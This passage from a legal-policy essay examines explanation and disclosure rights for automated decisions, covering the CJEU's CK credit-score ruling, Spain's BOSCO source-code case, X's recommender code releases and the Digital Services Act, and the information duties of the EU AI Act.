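Under the ruling, CK receives an explanation, while a regulator or court can see the material that the company wants to hide. This is better than what happened to Eric Loomis, whose judges accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS formula without seeing it. It also answers part of Busuioc and colleagues' objection, since someone independent may be able to check the owner's account against the system.

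However, the company largely controls whether it has to hand over secret material, because the duty applies only when the company thinks the information it must provide contains secrets. Since it does not have to disclose the algorithm, it can usually write an explanation that contains none. Richard de la Tour expected the right to threaten trade secrets only rarely, for much the same reason. A company that openly refuses to answer therefore has to show its material to the authority or a court, while one that sends a plausible but false explanation may never have to.

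The ruling also gives the reviewing authority or court a smaller role than the Vienna court had proposed. The Vienna court had asked whether this body could examine the secret material to establish whether it really was a trade secret and whether the company had told CK the truth. The CJEU addressed only the weighing of interests. It also did not adopt the advocate general's view that CK must be able to verify the explanation. It considered only whether she can check that her personal data are correct, and pointed to her separate right to see them. But CK could confirm that the company had her correct date of birth and still not know whether it had used the formula it described.

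The judgment does not stop a forum from checking more. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority can demand all the information it needs, and its staff must keep it confidential. With the formula and CK's data, the authority could recalculate her score and compare the result with what the company told her. For the invented lender, this would take a minute. The authority could also run the professor's comparisons without showing CK anyone else's data. Whether it does so depends on its staff, budget and willingness to investigate.

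The Vienna court also worried that if the evidence is checked in private, the person affected cannot contest it properly. She may know, for example, that she moved house a year earlier than the company's records show. The EU's directive on trade secrets addresses a similar problem in lawsuits over stolen secrets. A judge can limit access to sensitive documents to a few people, but these must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The CJEU quoted the directive but did not adopt this arrangement for people like CK, though it would have been sensible to do so.

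A claimant who suspects a false account still has several options. She can demand a copy of the score, which the CJEU treats as her personal data. She can make the same request to the phone operator, which also holds data about her, and compare the answers. If they differ, the agency has to explain how it reached the rating that was used. She can also go to court or complain to the authority, which can investigate and impose a fine.

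All of this works best when the false account contradicts something the person affected already knows. CK knew that the operator had refused her, so an excellent rating made no sense. If the company had reported a poor rating and blamed her age when the real cause was her address, she would have had no reason to suspect anything. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, she could not have set off a fire alarm, and detecting the false account would have required a patrol, such as the authority picking scores at random and recalculating them.

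### After the judgment

Within two weeks, the Austrian data protection authority announced in a circular to the trade association that represents credit agencies that it would apply the ruling immediately (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, because the information had to concern the individual case. Companies that invoked trade secrets would have to show them to the authority. The circular also reminded companies that the authority can fine them for failing to inform people or to cooperate with it.

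Other decisions reached similar conclusions. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* mentions that a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain which factors produced one person's score of 85.96 percent. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found that another agency, KSV1870, had acted unlawfully when its fully automated scoring caused a consumer to lose out on an energy contract.

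Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited who can use the right. In December 2025 it held that people are entitled to an explanation only if an automated decision has actually affected them significantly, and that the possibility of such an effect is not enough. The data protection authority had brought the appeal, arguing that a company's account was still incomplete after the company had added to it (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2025).

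In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score. A bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. Two years later, he asked the credit agency for information. The lower court sided with him because such scores generally play a decisive part in what the agency's customers do. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that ruling because nobody had established whether the mail-order company had made a specific decision about him, or what effect any such decision had.

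The court's position makes some sense, because the CJEU based the right to an explanation mainly on the right to contest a decision, and without a decision there is nothing to contest. But the mail-order company is more likely than the customer to know whether there was a decision. If an online shop doesn't offer a customer payment by invoice, he has little reason to think that an algorithm refused him. He can't find out how his score was calculated until somebody proves that it was used against him.

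PPC Land reports that on the same day the court ruled on another man's request for the statistical values that an agency had used to calculate his score. He argued that these values were his personal data because the agency had chosen them according to his age and where he lived. The court disagreed, reasoning that a score relates to a particular person, but a general statistic that may be the same for thousands of people does not become personal data because someone uses it in a calculation. The court left open whether the agency might have to reveal such values as part of explaining its logic.

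The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. No final ruling appears to be public, seven years after the Federal Administrative Court found in her favor.

Meanwhile, the law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws to reduce costs for businesses (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It included changes to Article 22. The Austrian court reads the right to an explanation as depending on that article, so if fewer decisions counted as automated, fewer would have to be explained. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, dropped those changes from an early draft of its position. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this.

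The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Austria, Germany and Estonia voted against the position. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

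The Commission's proposal also worries people who use the GDPR to find out how their employers treat them. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data to defend their rights as workers. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that the European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, predicted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that Parliament and the Council would need at least two to three years to agree, so the current rules may well apply until 2028.

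## Two releases of source code: a Spanish subsidy program and X's recommender

The CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation but not to the formula behind her score. Less than seven months later, on 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered a ministry to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills, to an outsider who had requested it. Twitter, now called X, had already published much of the code of its recommender, the system that chooses which posts people see. No court had ordered it to do so, and the company chose which parts to publish.

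BOSCO applies rules that the government wrote in advance, whereas X's recommender relies on a model that learned from users' behavior.

### How BOSCO decides

The Spanish discount, the *bono social*, takes 35 percent off the energy charge for "vulnerable" consumers and 50 percent for "severely vulnerable" ones. Most recipients qualify because their income is below a limit that depends on household size and on circumstances such as disability. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and people on a minimum pension for retirement or permanent disability.

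A customer applies to an electricity supplier, which enters her details into BOSCO. The program checks them against government databases and reports whether she meets the requirements or that it could not complete the check. The supplier has to follow the result. BOSCO gives a reason only when it could not complete the check. This sensibly keeps a rejected customer's income and family situation from the supplier, but nobody else tells her which requirement she failed either. In November 2024 Spain's data protection authority classed BOSCO's results as automated decisions under the GDPR, so she should now be able to demand an explanation like the one CK won.

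Existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018, under stricter rules. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for software that anyone may study and share, gives the numbers in *The social value of the freedom to study source code*. Close to 1.5 million recipients won approval, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Complicated forms could explain much of the gap, so these numbers do not show that BOSCO made mistakes. Civio, a Madrid nonprofit that investigates public bodies, had warned in 2018 that nearly two million households would miss out unless the government simplified the process. With the Spanish market regulator, it built an online tool that told people whether they qualified and filled in their forms. People whom BOSCO had refused then began to contact Civio.

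### Finding errors without the code

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of its tests, its source code, and any other document that showed how it worked. The ministry did not answer, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the body that reviews such refusals. The ministry told the Council that source code was not public information, because a program is neither "contents" nor a "document". In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property law.

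Civio received two documents, one describing what the program does and how, and the other listing types of applicant and how the program should respond to each. Using these, Civio reported two errors to the government. BOSCO was denying the discount to some eligible widowed pensioners, and it was asking large families for a consent that the rules did not require. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) calls the code itself crucial for checking that the rest of the program worked.

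Accounts of the widows' case do not fully agree with the rules. FSFE describes a retired widow who applied on the basis of her income and whom BOSCO automatically rejected. By its account, her status as a pensioner and widow entitled her to the discount even if her income was too high. But widowhood is not among the grounds in the Supreme Court's summary of the rules. A widow has to qualify through a minimum retirement or disability pension of her own, or through a low income. A correct program therefore has to check both, roughly like this:

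1. If she receives a minimum retirement or disability pension, approve her.
2. If not, compare her income with the limit for her household, and approve her if it is lower.
3. Otherwise, refuse her.

In a hypothetical case, a widow lives alone on a widow's pension of 9,000 euros a year, and the income limit is 12,000. She fails the first step but passes the second, so she should get the discount. If a programmer had made the first step final for anyone recorded as a pensioner, the program would refuse her without checking her income.

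BOSCO's actual mistake may have been different. A wrong income limit or an incorrect database entry for the widow's pension would have led to the same refusal. She could not tell which cause was responsible, because she would learn only that she did not meet the requirements. Someone with the source code could find the faulty instruction or rule it out. A faulty instruction affects every widow in the same position, whereas a clerk who misreads the rule gets only their own cases wrong.

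### Two defeats

Civio went to court for the code and lost in December 2021. The judge reasoned that an administrative body, not a computer program, decides who gets the discount, and that anyone who disagrees can appeal. The judge also found that the two documents showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly, so Civio's claims of errors had no basis. But Civio wanted to know whether the program did what it was supposed to do, and the documents described only what it was supposed to do.

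The judge added that when BOSCO cannot complete a check, the applicant is asked for documents and has not been refused. But the ministerial order on the discount, which the Supreme Court later quoted, requires the supplier to reject the application and pass on the program's reason. Busuioc and colleagues fear that courts will rely on incomplete accounts of systems they have not examined, and this is a clear example.

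The government's other main argument was security. The official whose unit ran BOSCO reported that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown flaw and use it to reach the databases connected to the program. These hold tax records and show, for example, who has a disability or has suffered gender-based violence. The official also warned that attackers could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In a second report, the National Cryptologic Centre stated that releasing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe.

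The National Court (Audiencia Nacional) accepted these arguments in April 2024 and dismissed Civio's appeal. The judges noted that Civio could have produced its own expert evidence but had not. Civio complained that they had accepted the official's report without question, and that well-written code would not contain the passwords to other databases. After the two defeats, Civio also had to pay 3,500 euros of the state's costs.

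By then the government's position looked inconsistent. It had published the code of Radar COVID, its app for tracing infections. Carme Artigas, then the state secretary for digitalisation and AI, had denied that opening BOSCO would harm data protection and intellectual property. The Transparency Council had also changed its mind, and it withdrew from the case when Civio appealed to the Supreme Court.

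### Why the Supreme Court ordered the release

Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) accepted more of the government's case in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) than the result suggests. Civio had argued that BOSCO merely translates the law into computer language, and that copyright does not cover laws or their official translations. The judges disagreed, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied. The judges also had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosure creates security risks, because this type of appeal covers only points of law.

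They disagreed about what followed from these points. Spain's transparency law allows a public body to withhold information only if the refusal is justified and proportionate, which requires weighing the harm from disclosure against the public interest in it. The National Court had listed the risks but had not weighed them against that interest.

On intellectual property, the judges reasoned that copyright exists mainly so that creators can recover their investment. The administration had created BOSCO itself, to carry out a public duty, and was not competing in a market. If it feared misuse, it could attach conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality.

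On security, they observed that the Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program. If it justified refusal, nobody could ever obtain any source code, and the legislature had not created such an absolute exception. They added that openness can also improve security, because programmers take more care and outsiders find flaws early. Radar COVID showed that publication was possible, and BOSCO's code contained no applicants' data. The government's description of BOSCO as a merely auxiliary tool also weakened its case for refusal, since a minor tool with a narrow task poses a limited risk.

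The rights of people applying for a benefit to help with their electricity bills weighed on the other side. The program decided their applications without giving reasons, any error would be repeated across many cases, and no independent authority supervised such programs.

The government's best argument was that the requirements are already public. A refused applicant can compare her circumstances with the law and prove that she qualifies, without knowing why the program got it wrong. This argument is stronger for BOSCO than for a secret credit score, which has no published rule to check against. But public requirements only help applicants who suspect a mistake and are willing to complain. Even if one of them wins her discount, the faulty instruction stays in the program.

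The Tribunal Supremo concluded that a "mere functional explanation" from the administration was not enough, because without the algorithm nobody could check in detail whether BOSCO's instructions matched the law. The same judgment also requires public authorities to explain to people, in terms they can understand, how the algorithms that make decisions about them work. Someone still needs the code to check that the explanation is true. The judges also noted that the GDPR's duty to explain does not require releasing source code but does not rule it out, so their decision is compatible with the one in CK's case.

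### How far the ruling reaches

According to Civio, the ruling now applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The judges were more cautious, writing that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code and leaving the weighing to each case. *COMENTARIO TRANSPARENCIA ALGORITIMCA* (2025), a Spanish legal commentary, asks whether a democratic state can accept secrecy by default or must make all its source code transparent, but the judges adopted neither position.

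Several of their reasons depended on the facts of the case. An agency that had bought its program from a company like Northpointe would have a stronger claim to protect intellectual property. If Spain sets up an independent authority to inspect such programs, an agency could argue that the public no longer needs to see the code. The suggested conditions could also weaken disclosure. If the ministry required confidentiality, Civio might find an error but be unable to show other programmers the lines that caused it.

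The ruling has no force outside Spain. FSFE notes that a 2016 French law already treats source code as a document the state must release in certain circumstances, although French courts have sometimes blocked access. A Dutch court let parliament keep the code of its debate-streaming app closed.

No public source appears to confirm that the ministry has handed over BOSCO's code or to describe what is in it. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says the ruling will let Civio look for further errors, but lists none. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights, has given Civio 25,000 euros to find out which Spanish authorities are not complying with the ruling and what excuses they give. Vink's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (2026) reports that Civio is preparing new requests about programs used in social security and public employment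 services, and will pick two or three cases to take to court. The errors known so far in BOSCO are those Civio found using the documents from 2019. That partial disclosure was therefore useful, although it cannot show how many errors remain.

### What Twitter published

Elon Musk promised to make Twitter's recommendation algorithm public before he bought the company in October 2022. On 31 March 2023 the company posted much of the code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, and described the system on its engineering blog. Each time a user opened the feed, the system picked about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed. A neural network with about 48 million weights then estimated how likely the user was to like, reply to or report each post, among other actions. Separate rules removed posts from blocked accounts and kept a single author from filling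 the feed.

A few days later, the company added the multipliers that turned these estimates into a score. They included:

| What the user might do | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply, and the author responds | 75 |
| Ask to see less of it, or mute or block the author | −74 |
| Report it | −369 |

The system multiplied each probability by its multiplier and added the results. Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying. The photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235. A provocative political post with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.025 + 0.675 = 0.70 and appears higher. But if the post also has a 0.2 percent chance of being reported by the user, it loses 369 × 0.002 = 0.738 points and falls below the photo.

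The company had originally chosen the multipliers so that each kind of reaction would contribute about equally on average. Replies are much rarer than likes, so their multiplier was larger. Marketers quickly took the table to mean that a reply was worth 27 likes, which is misleading. Still, the table did disclose that the company ranked posts by predicted reactions, and how strongly it tried to avoid posts that people would report.

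The probabilities, however, came from the neural network, and Twitter released neither the network's trained weights nor its training data. It also left out the code for advertising and much of the code for detecting abuse, citing users' privacy and safety. Keeping abuse detection secret is reasonable, since spammers would use the details to avoid it. Without the weights, though, readers could see how Twitter combined the predictions but not what the network would predict about a particular post. By contrast, someone with BOSCO's code and an applicant's details could work out by hand whether the applicant qualified.

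Releasing the weights would have helped only partly, because researchers would also have needed real users' private histories to run the model on. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar point about the missing models and data.

### What outsiders learned

Within hours of the code's release, readers found that it labelled authors as Democrats, Republicans, "power users" or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to measure how changes to the system affected each group, and the company soon deleted them. Readers had to rely on the company's account of what the labels were for.

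In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts about the Super Bowl attracted less attention than President Biden's. Outsiders could not use the code published at the end of March to determine what the company had been running in February. They also could not confirm that the company was running the published code in March, which is one of the problems Kroll and colleagues had raised about releasing source code.

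Researchers learned more about the recommender's effects by studying the posts it showed people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, describes a February 2023 experiment in which about 800 users rated posts from their own feeds and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The recommender showed them more political posts that were angry or hostile to the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it had picked. The researchers needed to see people's feeds for this, but not the source code.

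Twitter was making that kind of research harder at the time. In early 2023 it ended the free data access that many academics had used to study the platform, and later that year it changed its terms of service to ban automated collection of posts. The code it published revealed fairly little about how the recommender behaved, and the company restricted data that could have revealed more. It may have restricted the data for commercial reasons, since it wanted to sell it. Whatever the reason, an owner can choose what to disclose, just as it can choose what to include in an explanation.

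X published newer code in September 2025 and the code of a rebuilt recommender in January 2026. The new system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The transformer's design is adapted from Grok, the model made by Musk's AI company xAI. X said it had removed all the features that engineers had designed by hand and most of the hand-written rules. The network now learns what to recommend from each user's history of likes, replies and other reactions.

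This made the code shorter and easier to follow but less informative, because engineers had moved decisions from readable rules into the model's weights. The January release did not include the trained weights of X's model. It showed that the system still multiplies each predicted reaction by a number and adds the results, but it left out the values of these multipliers, which Twitter had published in 2023. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether X now rewards replies more than likes, or how heavily it penalises a post that people are likely to report.

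### What EU law lets others see

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, limits the owner's choice about what to disclose. Users mainly get an explanation, because a platform must state the main criteria of its recommender in its terms and conditions. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission can find out much more by demanding internal data, carrying out inspections, and requiring a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.

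The act also gives researchers two kinds of access. Those who meet certain conditions, such as independence from commercial interests, may study data that are already public on the platform. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study risks such as harm to elections or public health. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. For a learned recommender, such requests may be more useful than a code release, because researchers choose the question and can ask for the data needed to answer it.

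On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through its ban on automated collection. The other two concerned X's archive of advertisements and its blue check marks, which misled users about whether X had verified an account. X challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026.

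That decision did not cover the recommender, which the Commission has been investigating separately. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about the system and any recent changes to it. On 26 January 2026, six days after X published the code of its new recommender, the Commission extended the investigation to the switch to a Grok-based system. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the recommender's risks, which the published code does not show.

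## The EU AI Act: who receives what information

The Digital Services Act lets the Commission demand internal documents from the largest platforms, including X. For AI systems in general, the AI Act of 2024 sets out who receives what information. It treats an AI system as a product, much as older EU laws treat a toy or a lift. The maker is called the provider, and the professional customer that uses the system under its own authority is called the deployer. If a company sells a benefits office a program that scores claims, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. A family making a claim is neither, and the main dispute about the Act's information rules is how much that family, and people acting for it, can find out.

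Most of these rules cover high-risk systems. These are either safety components of products such as medical devices or systems with uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR, which the EU is still negotiating. As of December 2026, much of what follows has been adopted but does not yet apply.

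### The Dutch benefits affair

Busuioc and colleagues begin their article with the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which shows what an affected family might need to know. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The officials did not learn why the model had picked an application, so they could not have told the parents. The Dutch data protection authority later found the use of nationality discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros.

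The model was only one cause of the harm. Officials also reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature, because they thought the law required it, and for years the courts agreed. Studying the model could not have corrected that. But if the parents had seen the list of facts the model used, they would have noticed nationality, and if they had had its results, they could have checked how often it wrongly flagged foreigners.

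### What Busuioc and colleagues found in the draft

Busuioc and colleagues examined the Commission's 2021 draft, which called deployers "users". They objected that the draft let providers decide how transparent to be. A high-risk system had to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret its output. A provider could meet this requirement by saying how to read the output, explaining how the system reached it, or revealing the decision logic. Most providers would also certify their own compliance.

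Public authorities, whose decisions can ruin people, had to do little more than follow the provider's instructions. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries knew little about the algorithms they had outsourced. It also found that a responsible minister who had no information on an algorithm's quality referred to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues argue that authorities would demand more information from their suppliers if they had to disclose more themselves.

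The draft also gave outsiders almost no way to alert regulators to problems. People harmed by a system had no right to complain to the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act. Providers monitored their own products and reported serious incidents, while users reported faults to the provider. A regulator with few staff would therefore rely mainly on providers to tell it where to look. The authorities could obtain training data and sometimes source code, which Busuioc and colleagues acknowledge as real disclosure, but confidentiality rules would largely prevent them from sharing what they found with journalists, campaigners or parliaments.

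### Who receives what in the adopted Act

Parliament and the member states changed the draft considerably before they adopted it. With the 2026 amendments, information flows as follows:

| Recipient | What they receive | Who writes it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Instructions for use | Provider | Regulator; deployers in part, from their own results |
| The public | Database entries; notices about chatbots and deepfakes | Provider; public authorities for database entries on their own use; deployers of every kind for deepfake notices | Regulator |
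| People affected by a decision | Notice that a high-risk system is in use; an explanation on request | Deployer, relying on the provider's instructions | Regulator or court |
| Market surveillance authorities | Technical documentation and incident reports; training data and, on conditions, source code | Provider and deployer write the documents; the data and code already exist | The authority itself |
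| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents, through the market surveillance authority | Provider and deployer | The body, which can ask the regulator for a test |
| AI Office (part of the Commission) | Technical documentation of general-purpose models, on request | Developer | AI Office, by evaluating the model |
| The public | Summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Developer | AI Office, to a limited extent |

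Only regulators have a general right of access to the AI system itself, while everyone else receives an account written by a provider or deployer.

### The provider's instructions

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text of Article 13. The provider's instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

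The final text added two items to the draft: features of the system that help explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret it. But providers must supply these only "where applicable". Four of the seven items on a system's characteristics and performance are qualified in this way. One of the four is how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which would have shown a Dutch benefits office whether its model worked worse for foreigners. The draft required this information without qualification, but the final text requires it only "when appropriate".

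Suppose the invented lender had bought its scoring program from a vendor. The vendor could state how accurately the program predicts defaults, warn that it is less reliable for the self-employed, and explain that a score of 100 or more means approval. The lender would know that addresses affect the score, because it has to enter them, but it might never learn that living in district P lowers an applicant's score by 20 points. The vendor's duty to disclose this depends on what is "appropriate", and the vendor is the first to judge that. No outside assessor has to check the instructions before the program goes on sale, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can require an outside assessor.

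The wording is loose because the same article covers exam-grading software, border-control tools and credit scores, and a detailed list that suited one would be useless for another. Official standards could make the wording more precise, but their delay was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the rules. For now, the criticism that providers have too much discretion still holds.

### Duties for public authorities

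The criticism about public authorities mostly no longer applies. Before a public body uses a system from Annex III, it must register that use in an EU database, and it may not use a system that the provider has failed to register. It must assign trained people to oversee the system, and it must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public bodies and private deployers must both tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, so the lender would have to tell its applicants.

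Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry it out before they first use a system. They have to describe:

- how, for how long and how often they will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do to them;
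- how humans will oversee it;
- what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

This would have obliged the Dutch tax authority to consider in advance how its model might affect families with a migration background. But deployers write the assessment themselves, using the provider's information about risks, and may rely on one the provider has already made. A ministry that refers questions to its supplier could therefore submit an assessment that largely repeats the supplier's view. The market surveillance authority receives the full assessment, while the public sees a summary in the database.

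Busuioc and colleagues proposed that authorities make companies give up trade secrecy as a condition of selling high-risk systems to the state. The Act does not require this, but it does not stop a government from writing such a condition into its contracts.

### What the public can look up

For high-risk systems, the database will hold a concise description of the data a system uses and its operating logic. The draft did not include this description. A journalist who had found "nationality" in the entry for a benefits model would have had something to report. But the provider writes the description and could put "personal details of the applicant" instead.

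Anyone can read these entries unless the system is for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. Those systems are registered in a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. According to the text of Article 49 reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, even this section omits the description of data and logic and the summary of the impact assessment. The police have good reasons to hide how they look for suspects, but these do not explain why regulators should get less information about these systems than the public gets about others.

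Private deployers do not have to register. A job applicant can look up a hiring program in the database, but the database does not show which employers use it.

A provider can also decide that a system whose use is listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The high-risk duties then don't apply, but the provider still has to register the system. The Act originally also required a short public summary of the provider's grounds and a list of the countries where it offers the system. The European Union deleted both requirements in 2026 to reduce costs. The provider still has to state which exception it relies on and give regulators its full assessment if they ask. Outsiders can therefore see that a company has exempted itself but can no longer read its reasoning. Leaving out the summary saves companies little work, since they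 have to do the assessment anyway. A system that profiles people, as the Dutch model did, cannot be exempted this way.

Article 50, like Article 13, has "transparency" in its heading, but its duties are much simpler and do not include explaining how a system works. It has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever a system's level of risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. Providers must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect, and those whose products were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission has published guidelines on these duties and that there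 is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85 of the final Act, anyone who has grounds to think that somebody has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *What Are the Rights Provided by the EU AI Act* notes that this covers companies and organisations as well as individuals, so a group like Civio could complain without finding a victim. Article 85 addresses the objection that the draft had no right to complain, but it is weaker than the equivalent GDPR right. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act gives complainants no right to a decision, or to go to court if the authority does nothing.

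Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. In the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, a person can demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Four conditions apply:

1. The deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
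2. The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
3. The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
4. EU law does not already give them this right elsewhere.

The last condition means that CK, the Austrian phone customer, would still have to rely on the GDPR. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that the new right may have little practical effect for this reason. The new right could matter where humans make the final decision. If an official weighs a model's output against other evidence, the decision may fall under the AI Act but outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

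The Dutch parents might still have had trouble. The tax authority's model selected applications for checking, and the authority could have argued that choosing whom to check was not yet a decision with legal effects, and that the later decision to reclaim the money rested on what officials found. A parent could answer that officials would not have checked the application without the score. The words "on the basis of the output" seem to allow either reading, and courts will have to decide between them.

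BEUC, the European consumer organisation that had campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A deployer may be unable to provide such an explanation. People can demand one from the benefits office but not from the company that built the model, and the office's knowledge of the model comes from the instructions it received. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examine this problem using a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. They define a system as transparent to someone to the degree that it can answer the questions that person's role entitles them to ask.

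A job candidate who asks why she was rejected is asking about the whole process, including the vendor's scoring, the municipality's criteria, the other candidates and the recruiter's choice. Under the Act, the vendor documents the tool and the municipality documents its use. Both may do so correctly and her question may still go unanswered, for instance if the tool passes on a single score without recording what went into it. Brännström and colleagues warn that an explanation method applied to such a system can still produce an answer, but one that is approximate at best and misleading at worst. They propose checking, before installing a system, whether it will be able to supply answers to the questions people are entitled to ask. A benefits office could do this while it can still buy a different system. Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether people will understand the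 answers.

### What regulators can see, and whom they may tell

Market surveillance authorities have full access to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data, as far as they need them. With the Dutch model's data, an authority could have measured how often the model wrongly flagged applicants of each nationality. To get source code, an authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to assess compliance. Unlike the draft, the final text also requires the authority to have first exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient. This is a real loss for a program like BOSCO, whose code contains the rule, but it matters less for a model that learned from data.

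Regulators also depend less on providers for warnings than they would have under the draft. They receive complaints, as well as impact assessments from deployers. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authority, and one that sees a risk to health, safety or rights must inform the authority and stop using the system. Police forces may leave sensitive operational data out of these reports. Still, most routine information about how a system performs comes from the provider's own monitoring, and deployers watch for problems using the provider's instructions. Busuioc and colleagues' worry about dependence therefore remains partly justified, and how far it proves true will depend on how many people complain and how many staff the authorities have to investigate.

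Equality bodies, data protection authorities and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents too. The original Act let them ask companies directly. Since the Omnibus, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. Rights bodies keep any powers to ask companies directly under other laws, as the Dutch data protection authority can under the GDPR. Companies now have a single point of contact under the Act, but rights bodies have to wait for another agency, which may have less interest in discrimination.

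The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for certain systems, including most systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside them and systems built into the largest platforms. It will therefore probably oversee Grok on X. The AI Office can inspect company premises, copy records and order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", so officials can compare what a company tells them with the system itself. A company that gives the office misleading information risks a fine, and the office must publish its decisions on violations.

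The public will learn much less than the regulators. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code", according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute. An authority that found a flaw in a model used to assess welfare claims could order the provider to fix it, but could not simply give the code to a newspaper or a university. The article refers to exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, which protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. These exceptions help whistleblowers more than they help officials who want a second opinion on the code.

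One argument for confidentiality is that companies would fight every request for information if the answer might reach competitors. Busuioc and colleagues accept that some disclosure can go to independent supervisors only. But their complaint that secrecy keeps other forums from taking up what regulators find still mostly holds, because parliaments and journalists must rely mainly on the regulator's word to judge whether it did its job. Article 78 probably would not have prevented the release of BOSCO's code. It covers information that people obtain while applying the Act, whereas Civio asked a ministry for its own program under a national access law.

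### When the duties begin

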